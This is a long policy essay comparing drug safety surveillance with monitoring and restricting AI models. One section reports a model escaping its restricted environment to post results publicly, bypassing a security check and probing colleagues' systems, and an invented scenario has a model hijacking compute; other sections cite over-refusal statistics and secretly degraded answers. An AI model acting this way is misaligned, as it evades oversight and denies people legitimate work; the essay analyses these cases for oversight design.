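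A ratio of 3 doesn't mean the drug triples the risk, because the calculation leaves out how many people took each drug.

| | This drug | All other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of liver failure | 30 | 100 |
| All reports | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that mention liver failure | 3% | 1% |
| Users | 10 million | 10 million |
| Reports of liver failure per million users | 3 | 10 |

The suspicious drug has fewer reports of liver failure per user than the other drugs. Its ratio is high because people report few other problems with it. If the manufacturer fixed an unrelated problem and the drug's other reports halved, the ratio would rise to nearly 6, even though the drug's effect on the liver had not changed.

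Most harms also go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median underreporting rate of 94% for side effects. At that rate, 30 reports would represent about 500 cases. Underreporting can also distort the ratio, because the share of cases reported differs from harm to harm. For example, news coverage of a drug or a lawsuit can bring in many reports of one harm within weeks.

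The FDA's Sentinel system can supply the missing number of users. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the same query on them when the FDA asks, and return summary results. Analysts can then compare how often a harm occurs among people who took one drug and among similar people who took another, whether or not any doctor suspected a connection.

The blood thinner dabigatran (Pradaxa) shows why that matters. After approving the drug in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the older drug it was meant to replace. But doctors already knew that warfarin causes bleeding, so few reported it. When the FDA checked the records in Sentinel's pilot version in 2012, new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin. In a larger FDA study of Medicare patients in 2014, dabigatran users had more major bleeding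 in the stomach and gut than warfarin users, but fewer strokes, less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths. Restricting dabigatran because of the first reports would probably have led to more deaths.

The 2007 law that created REMS also lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a serious risk after approval, but only if reports and Sentinel would not be enough to answer the question.

### What AI providers can and can't see

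An AI provider can calculate reports per million conversations directly, without needing a reporting ratio, because its logs show how many people use each version of a model and how often. It can also search the conversations, unless a customer has arranged for the provider not to keep them.

A provider seldom learns what happens to users after a conversation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people a week. OpenAI can't tell from its logs how many of them hurt themselves, got help or felt better the next day. Hospitals record suicide attempts, but their records usually don't show that the patient had been talking to a chatbot.

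User complaints are a poor way to detect harm, particularly from flattery and delusion, because a person whom a chatbot has persuaded of something false has no reason to complain. Before OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that it later withdrew for flattering users, it tried the model on a small group, who seemed to like it.

Searching logs for rare harms also produces many false alarms. For the chatbot with 10,000 dangerous replies in a billion conversations, an automated monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless conversations would raise about 9,000 correct alerts and a million false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. A slower second check that keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 1% of the false ones would leave about 8,100 correct and 10,000 false, which a team of reviewers could manage. The provider should also have people read a random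 sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag, to learn what it misses.

Public collections of incident reports, such as the AI Incident Database, rely largely on news coverage. They help people learn what kinds of harm occur, and they can include cases that a provider would rather not publicize. But they can't show which chatbot is safest, because reporters write most about the famous ones and the collections' editors don't know how many people use each.

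AI researchers could borrow Sentinel's design to measure outcomes without pooling private conversations. Several providers could run the same query on their own logs and return only counts. With users' consent, a health system could check whether people who had long conversations about suicide later needed emergency care. Such a study would have to account for people in distress being more likely to have those conversations.

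### Legal duties to report

Some AI providers now have to report serious incidents to the authorities.

| Rules | Who must report | What and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 for a death | Postponed to December 2027 for most systems |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the most capable models | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
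| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A yearly count of referrals to crisis services | First reports due in July 2027 |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems are the closest to drug surveillance. They require providers to plan how they will collect data on a system's performance throughout its life. These rules were to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to delay them, until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules don't cover most general chatbots.

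The European Commission's voluntary code for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. If someone dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, for example, the provider may first learn of it from the family's lawsuit a year later.

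SB 53's critical safety incidents include injuries or deaths from theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require a report about a single teenager harmed by a companion chatbot. SB 243 does apply to those chatbots, but a count of referrals is hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at recognizing them.

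### Four stages of responding to an incident

Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. The FDA had data on unsafe fentanyl prescribing for years before it announced a serious change to its fentanyl program. O'Brien and colleagues adapt a four-stage process from cybersecurity that is meant to prevent such delays. They recommend that one team run it, such as a security operations center that works around the clock.

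In the first stage, preparation, the developer lists the ways its model could cause severe harm, decides what evidence of each will trigger a response, and writes down what the response will be. For example, if there is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous model. Those customers also need a fallback, such as older software or human operators, in case they lose the model too.

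Preparation includes deciding who may act. A fully automatic response suits harms that happen too fast for people to meet and decide. For slower harms, a company can let any of several people stop the system. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line could pull to halt production.

The second stage is monitoring. Besides watching its logs, a developer can keep testing the released model, invite outsiders to look for faults, and follow news reports. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms and approved activity, such as security tests, and pass serious incidents to someone with the authority to respond.

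In the third stage, execution, the company first contains the harm and then tries to remove its cause. Blocking an account to contain the harm can take minutes, while retraining the model to remove the cause may take weeks and can introduce new faults. Conditions of use are mainly valuable at this point because the company can impose them while it works on the repair. The company also tells the government and other developers whose models may have the same fault.

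The last stage is recovery. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model found capable of causing a catastrophe, with tests that ideally involve outsiders. They also point out that a company that has promised customers almost no downtime is under pressure to restore a dangerous model early, so contracts should make an exception for such cases.

An invented scenario shows how the stages fit together. At one in the morning, a model starts giving customers irrelevant replies. One copy of the model has been hijacking requests to other copies to get more computing power for a task. Once users mark 3% of replies as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule suspends the service for all but a few essential customers. By five, the night team knows that a hack has occurred, but not who is behind it. The chief executive is asleep, but the team leader shuts the model down, as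 the written plan allows.

The trigger in this scenario could have been better. Only about one in ten bad replies goes to a person, and the rest go to other software, which doesn't report them. Even if people report every bad reply they get and no good ones, complaints reach 3% of replies only when about 30% of all replies are bad. A developer that relies on complaints should work out how much harm must happen before they reach the trigger.

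### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

A real case followed much the same course on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of its own staff and monitored their use. The model did things that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, but this model often kept trying. In one case, it was supposed to share its results only inside the company, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. In another, it worked around a security check while trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. Many of the individual steps looked acceptable, so controls that judged one action at a time did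 not stop it.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that tracks a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks between then and its July 20 announcement.

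The case supports starting with a small, monitored group. Few people depended on the model, so pausing it disrupted few people, and OpenAI could see in detail what had gone wrong. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no counts, and it based its tests on the incidents and checked the safeguards on situations from the same period, so the result may not carry over to new kinds of misbehavior.

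"Low severity" was also partly luck. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, and failed. A stricter reviewer would judge such actions by the damage they could have done.

It's unclear whether a law like SB 53 would require a company to report an episode like this. The law requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But OpenAI says the model openly described its attempt to get around the security check, so the episode may not count as deception. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments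 they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Can monitoring replace evidence before release?

The FDA has been considering whether a company that promises to monitor a medical AI product closely could sell it with less evidence that it is safe.

The FDA's outside advisers discussed AI for mental health in November 2025. They considered products intended to diagnose or treat a condition, which the FDA regulates as medical devices, not general chatbots that people use for support. According to the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had by then authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

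The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could reach people who would otherwise wait a long time for help, but worried that it would miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice or get worse as its maker updated it. They wanted companies to watch for declining performance, excessive use and gradual expansion into uses the FDA had not approved, and to give doctors and patients a clear way to report harm.

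The committee's view of the risk depended heavily on the conditions of use. Members considered the same kind of chatbot much riskier if people could get it without a prescription, and riskier still if it also made the diagnosis. If it were sold without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, they wanted reliable proof of the diagnosis and identity controls to keep others from using it. For children, they wanted strict limits on use and continuous oversight by a clinician.

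Several speakers doubted that monitoring could make up for weak initial evidence. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later, and wanted companies to show before approval how a model's behavior might change. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a research and advocacy group, questioned how an understaffed agency could evaluate products that change constantly. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built a therapy chatbot called Therabot, thought developers should test their products continuously and the FDA should audit how they do it. In his trial, staff monitored every message in near real time, which would be expensive for a product with a million users.

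In August 2026, the FDA asked the public whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The question comes from its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA's paper does not change policy or settle whether the agency would need new legal powers.

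This would extend what the FDA already does. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the briefing paper for that year's meeting, explains that the agency balances the evidence it collects before a device goes on sale against what it can collect later, so that patients don't wait too long for the device. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain harms from devices, while patients and individual doctors can choose whether to report them.

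Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the kinds of monitoring under consideration. A company could repeat its original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks how a company should detect changes to a model it rents from another developer. Such changes can alter the device without its manufacturer doing anything.

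Rare harms partly justify relying on monitoring after release instead of larger trials before it. No affordable trial will detect a failure that affects 1 patient in 100,000, so requiring ever larger trials delays a useful product and reveals little about its rarest dangers. But monitoring detects a harm only after people have been hurt, and the number hurt depends on how well the company tracks its patients. Suppose a device seriously harms 1 in 10,000 patients, and its maker restricts it after learning of three cases.

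| Share of harms the maker learns about | People harmed before it acts | Patients treated by then |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, as with voluntary drug reports | 50 | 500,000 |
| 60%, with active follow-up | 5 | 50,000 |

A company that wants to sell with less evidence should therefore have to start with few patients and follow up with them rather than just wait for complaints. A company has no excuse for discovering a common failure only after release, because an ordinary trial would have found it. If a therapy chatbot mishandles 1 in 50 conversations about suicide, a trial should reveal that before customers use it.

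The FDA has little experience of its own to draw on. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the agency does not appear to have authorized any device built on generative AI, although Innolitics names one narrow function, used under a clinician's supervision, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

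Part of the disagreement is about who should do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked earlier about monitoring medical AI in general, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements. A company that won't accept more monitoring has a weak case for being allowed to provide less evidence before sale.

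### A rule for tightening or lifting a restriction

Providers have mostly tightened and loosened restrictions without saying what evidence would change their minds. Microsoft raised Bing's turn limit from five to 30 within four months without publishing a harm rate to justify any of the increases. A provider could instead write down the rule for changing a restriction when it imposes one. It needs to specify which harm to monitor, how to measure it, what level calls for action, when the next review will happen, and who can act.

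The example below is for an imaginary companion chatbot with a cap of 30 turns per session.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Replies that encourage self-harm |
| Measure | Users who received at least one such reply, in a random sample of 100,000 users each month |
| Level now | About 10 |
| Investigate | 15 or more in a month |
| Tighten the cap to 10 turns | 20 or more in a month |
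| Lift the cap | A trial group without it does no worse over three months |
| Review date | Every three months, and before any major change to the model |
| Authority | The head of safety, or the senior person on duty |

The measure counts people instead of sessions, so the provider can't improve its figures by cutting long conversations into short ones. The sample includes conversations that no user complained about. Reviewing so many would require an automated first pass and people to confirm what it finds.

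There are two thresholds because small counts vary by chance. Even if the true rate stays at 10 a month, the provider will see 15 or more in about one month out of 12. The table shows what each threshold would do by itself.

| Threshold | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the rate stays at 10 a month | Chance of noticing within a month if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 65% | 90% |
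| 20 | 4% | 53% |

Acting on 15 would catch most real increases quickly, but the provider would probably restrict its users needlessly at least once a year. Acting only on 20 would nearly eliminate needless restrictions but miss almost half of all doublings in the first month. A reasonable compromise is to investigate at 15 and restrict at 20. If one more case could be catastrophic, as with help toward a biological weapon, the provider should act on the first case.

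Lifting a restriction needs different evidence, because a low rate of harm under a cap could mean either that the danger has passed or that the cap is working. The trial group can help distinguish the two, but more months under the same cap can't. If the cap makes no difference, each group should have about 30 cases in three months. That is enough to detect a doubling of harm when the cap is removed, but not a 20% increase, so a provider that cares about smaller increases needs a larger sample or more time.

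A review may find that a cap never helped. The provider should then lift it, even if harm is still common, and look for something that works. The review should also check whether a restriction that once helped is still needed. It may not be if the danger has become small for most of the people it covers, as with clozapine's monthly blood tests, or if people can get the same capability from a freely downloadable model.

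Without a fixed date, a review of a restriction may never happen, because a manager who lifts the restriction takes the blame if something goes wrong, while nobody blames a manager for leaving it in place. One remedy is for the restriction to expire unless somebody renews it and gives reasons. Automatic expiry suits a session cap but would be reckless for limits on access to hacking tools, which should stay until somebody makes the case for removing them.

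Whoever has the authority to tighten a restriction should be able to use it without permission from the people whose revenue would fall. An outside body can also hold this authority. For example, the US government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only three days after their launch. But a fast order is most useful when the reasons for it are public. If the order states the harm and the threshold, the company knows what to fix, and its customers can judge how long they will probably wait.

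## The burden on legitimate users, and how to weigh it

A provider has to weigh the harm a restriction prevents against the burden it places on legitimate users. If it considers only the harm prevented, it will never find a restriction too strict, because shutting everyone out prevents the most harm.

### Wrongful refusals and interrupted work

Most wrongful refusals come from filters and safety training, which aren't conditions of use. But whose requests they block depends on access tiers, so wrongful refusals are part of the burden on users outside a tier.

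Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often three models refused legitimate requests. The 2,390 requests came from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs.

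The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team", but only 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements and repeated the tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim permission too. These results are a good argument for access tiers, in which the provider checks the claim once so that the model doesn't have to assess it in each request.

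The three models date from 2024, and the count includes vague or deflecting answers as well as flat refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects the results that outside testers got for a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5, when it launched in June 2026.

| Tester | Material | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8% |
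| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Passing blocked requests to a weaker model can remove most of the burden. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when the older Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. This approach helps less with work that only the stronger model can do.

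Anthropic expected these mistakes. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. For cybersecurity, the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* says programmers would see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the new version was allowed to look for vulnerabilities. Requests for professional biology research still went to a weaker model.

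A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests about designing proteins. Each task came in three versions: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one about a toxin or a pathogen under strict legal controls. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

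The researchers also scored how well each model told the versions apart, using a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching high-risk requests, so its extra caution seems to have fallen mainly on harmless work. Even a high-risk label doesn't prove bad intent, since a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could be the start of an antidote.

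A single refusal is a minor inconvenience if the user can rephrase the request, but it can end an automated job that has many steps. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of being blocked, about 60% of jobs finish. Requests that are allowed may also take longer. OpenAI warns some users that extra safety checks will take time, and offers a faster but less capable model instead.

These interruptions affect small firms directly. To end the government's restrictions in June, Anthropic added a filter that it says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs a small security company, objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do such work all day. She adds that most organizations that need help will never qualify for the less restricted model.

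### Delay, lost privacy and sudden withdrawal

Some applicants to the cybersecurity programs are approved within a business day, according to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a post by the technology services company WWT. That is fast enough for planned work but may be too slow during an attack, so the post advises companies to apply beforehand. Hugging Face's response team had no time to wait when hosted models refused to process its logs, so it turned to an open-weight model. One advantage, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), was that the attacker's data and the credentials it referenced never left the company's own machines.

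OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers", but the program is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. A biologist at a small college without such an agreement can face the same friction but can't apply.

Account security also adds delays. An individual member of OpenAI's Daybreak program who loses every means of signing in must wait 48 hours to recover the account with a saved recovery key. Without a key, the member may lose the account permanently. These rules make account theft much less likely, but they will occasionally lock out legitimate owners.

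Identity checks and data retention both reduce privacy. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. Anthropic later exempted eligible business customers from the requirement.

Drug safety programs put similar pressure on patients to consent. One patient interviewed by Sarpatwari and colleagues disliked the data sharing but said, "if I am not doing it, they don't give me the medication." Consent means little if the person needs the product and can't get it elsewhere.

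Sudden withdrawal disrupts customers most, because they have built work around the model. Anthropic received the US government's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and had to cut off every customer. By contrast, OpenAI has told customers that it will remove an older cybersecurity model from its developer service on February 1, 2027, which gives them time to plan a replacement.

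Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in one version of Firefox. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. These are reasons to expect a large burden on defenders, but nobody seems to have counted the repairs that the 19-day interruption delayed.

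### Why most of the people blocked are innocent

Even an accurate check will block mostly innocent people if malicious users are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are malicious. A check that stops 90 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would block about 10,000 innocent people.

| | Blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious users | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 legitimate users | 9,999 | 989,901 |

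The check blocks about 111 legitimate users for each malicious one. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm each malicious user could do. If each wrongful block costs a user $50 in lost time, the total cost is about $500,000.

| Harm each malicious user would do | Harm prevented | Harm prevented minus burden |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $45,000 | −$455,000 |
| $5,600 | $504,000 | About zero |
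| $1 million | $90 million | +$89.5 million |

The check makes no sense for stopping petty spam, but it is easy to justify if it stops people who would otherwise shut down a hospital. The possible harm from biological weapons is so large that a provider could accept many more wrongful blocks, provided the check stops people who could carry out an attack.

A more precise check can reduce the burden on legitimate users, but we need to know its miss rate to judge whether it does so safely. Suppose the provider retrains the check and wrongful blocks fall by 85%, from about 10,000 to 1,500. If the check still stops 90 malicious users, there are now about 17 wrongful blocks for each malicious user stopped. If it stops only 60, the ratio is 25, which still looks like progress. But if each malicious user would do $1 million of harm, the 30 who now get through do $30 million of harm, while legitimate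 users save about $425,000.

Anthropic's announcement of its 85% reduction doesn't include a miss rate. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests (those with both helpful and harmful applications). The change was probably an improvement, given how broad the first filter was, but outsiders can't calculate by how much.

### Calculating benefit minus burden

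A complete estimate has to include evasion and substitution. A simple version is:

Net benefit = H × C × R × S − B

H is the expected harm without the restriction. C is the share of risky use that the restriction covers, and R is the reduction it achieves in that use. S is the share of that reduction that remains after people switch to other tools. If they switch to a tool that allows 80% as much harm, S is 20%. B is the burden on legitimate users. The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative.

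The first is a session cap on a companion chatbot with a million adult users. Without the cap, 100 of them a year suffer serious harm, valued at $200,000 each, so H is $20 million. The cap regularly interrupts 200,000 users and costs each of them $10, $20 or $40 a year.

| Companion chatbot cap | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm that arises beyond the cap (C) | 70% | 50% | 30% |
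| Reduction in that use (R) | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Share not lost to substitution (S) | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Harm prevented | $5.9 million | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Burden (B) | $2 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Net benefit | +$3.9 million | −$2 million | −$7.6 million |

The published evidence doesn't rule out any of the three columns. In the middle one, the cap would break even only if nobody moved to another service. If resets erase warning signs, R could be negative, and the cap would then do harm even without counting the inconvenience.

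Some readers will object to putting a dollar value on a suicide attempt or a lonely person's conversation. The provider can instead report the number of people affected. In the middle case, the cap prevents ten serious harms a year and interrupts 200,000 people, so someone still has to decide whether preventing one serious harm justifies interrupting 20,000 people.

The second example is an access tier for a model that is good at hacking. Attackers with unrestricted use of the model would do $1 billion of damage a year. The tier's burden is $150 million, made up of $100 million in lost work and $50 million in damage from attacks that defenders would have prevented with the model. If approval is slow, both parts of the burden double.

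| Cybersecurity tier | At launch | At launch, with slow approval | After a similar open-weight model appears | Same, with ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without the tier (H) | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Share covered (C) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reduction (R) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Share not lost to substitution (S) | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Harm prevented | $336 million | $336 million | $56 million | $560 million |
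| Burden (B) | $150 million | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Net benefit | +$186 million | +$36 million | −$94 million | +$410 million |

If the harm is $1 billion, the tier breaks even when S is about 27%, so it can go from worthwhile to wasteful as S falls, even if its rules stay the same. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that restrictions on Mythos are pointless because open-weight models are catching up. That follows only if S has fallen below the break-even point, and the last column shows that even a small S can justify the tier if the possible harm is large. Providers can also reduce the burden by approving users faster, which raises the net benefit without letting in more attackers.

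The June order against Fable 5 looks poor by this calculation, at least for the technique that prompted it. Amazon researchers got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, S was close to zero for that technique, but every customer bore the burden. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though Moussouris, who saw Amazon's findings, also said publicly that the prompts supported defensive work. The government may have feared that worse techniques would follow, and those would raise H and S.

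The formula multiplies its terms, so modest errors in each can produce a large error in the result. If C, R and S are each half as large as the provider assumed, the restriction prevents only an eighth as much harm as expected. A provider should therefore publish a range of estimates and say which input would change the decision.

### Who pays and who gains

The formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A restriction that costs 100,000 people $10 each has the same B as one that costs 100 people $10,000 each, but the second could ruin a small firm.

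Cybersecurity tiers mostly protect people who never use the model, such as hospital patients and bank customers whom an attack would hurt. Honest users outside the tier bear the burden and may lose business to approved rivals. Foreign organizations may wait longest for approval. Anthropic, for example, at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organizations. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor and former White House adviser, told Scientific American that this kind of exclusion can also harm the United States, because attackers can enter American systems through a weaker partner abroad.

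The burdens and benefits of a cap on companion chatbots fall more on the same group, because the heaviest users include both the people most at risk and the people who value the product most, and one person can be both. Age checks distribute them less evenly, because adults mistaken for minors are burdened to protect someone else. Burdens can also outlast the risk, as they did for patients who still needed monthly blood tests after years of safe treatment with clozapine.

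### The provider's mixed motives

Restrictions can save providers money. A model processes the whole conversation again for every reply, so one conversation of 50 equal-length turns means processing 1,275 turns' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 50). Splitting the same 50 turns into ten conversations of five means processing only 150. The saving is smaller when providers store text the model has already processed, but a session cap may still pay for itself even if it prevents no harm.

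Restrictions can also hold back competitors. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly limited the model's help with some work on developing advanced AI. It said it was concerned about AI that speeds up its own development, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently gave worse answers in order to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized after protests and made the limits visible.

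The average burden was tiny, but secrecy made it worse for the few people affected. A researcher who gets a refusal can appeal or try another model, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer without knowing it may waste a week on it and won't appear in any count of complaints.

The same suspicion arises in biology, where Anthropic has its own research lab and so has something to gain when other labs get a weaker model. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reported the opening in September, when the company's public model still sent professional biology questions to a weaker one. Nothing shows that Anthropic restricted the model's use in biology to help its own lab, and its fear of biological weapons is reasonable.

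Commercial pressure also discourages restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues list financial, reputational and legal reasons for a developer to avoid restricting a model, and warn that a company that withdraws a model for safety reasons may lose ground to a less careful competitor. Anthropic presented looser filters for Fable 5.1 and a lower price together, as responses to customer complaints. It may have loosened the filters because they had improved, because it wanted more sales, or both.

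Users notice when a company benefits from the rules it sets. Of the 63 patients and caregivers whom Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed about drug programs, 20 thought the program existed to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor. A self-interested restriction can still protect people, but the company's motive is a reason to let outsiders check the figures on whether it works.

### Measuring effect and burden together

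If a provider staggers the start of a restriction and chooses the order at random, it can compare groups with and without the restriction in the same week, so a news story or a model update affects both. If the largest customers went first instead, a difference between the groups might only reflect customer size. Anthropic already planned to phase in the system that keeps business customers' data on their own cloud.

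The same method could measure the harm from slow approval. When qualified applicants outnumber reviewers, the provider could review them in random order, then compare how many flaws the early and late groups fix. This would not lengthen the average wait.

A trial that randomly assigns people to different session caps should measure the burden as well as harmful replies. The provider could record how often the cap interrupted something people valued, and ask whether they continued on another service. The provider would then have estimates of R, S and B from one trial.

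The trial would have to be large to detect the benefit. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users a month receive a reply that encourages self-harm, and a cap cuts that by a quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the provider needs about 730,000 people in each group for three months. If the cap also doubles the share of users who complain of interruptions, from 5% to 10%, about 430 people per group are enough to detect the increase. A small trial would therefore detect the extra complaints but miss the reduction in harmful replies, and the provider might wrongly conclude that the cap has no benefit.

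Surveys of current users would have the opposite bias. Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed only people who had taken the drug or cared for someone who had, so they didn't hear from patients who gave up before starting. An AI provider should therefore also contact people who abandoned an application or closed their account.

When random assignment isn't possible, researchers can compare users just above and just below a threshold. OpenAI takes automatic action when an organization's suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes a set level. If that level were 100 flagged requests a day, organizations with 98 and 102 would probably be similar, except that only the second would face the action. Researchers could compare their later misuse, complaints and cancellations. An attacker who knows the level can stay just below it, so an unusual cluster of accounts there would be a warning sign. The result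 would apply only near the threshold, and an organization with 5,000 flagged requests might respond quite differently.

Dates can serve as thresholds too. On the day it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new developer accounts from using an editing feature that people had exploited to copy Claude's reasoning, while existing accounts kept it. Researchers could compare accounts opened just before and just after that day. But a launch attracts different customers from an ordinary day, so they would also need to make the same comparison around an earlier launch that had no such rule.
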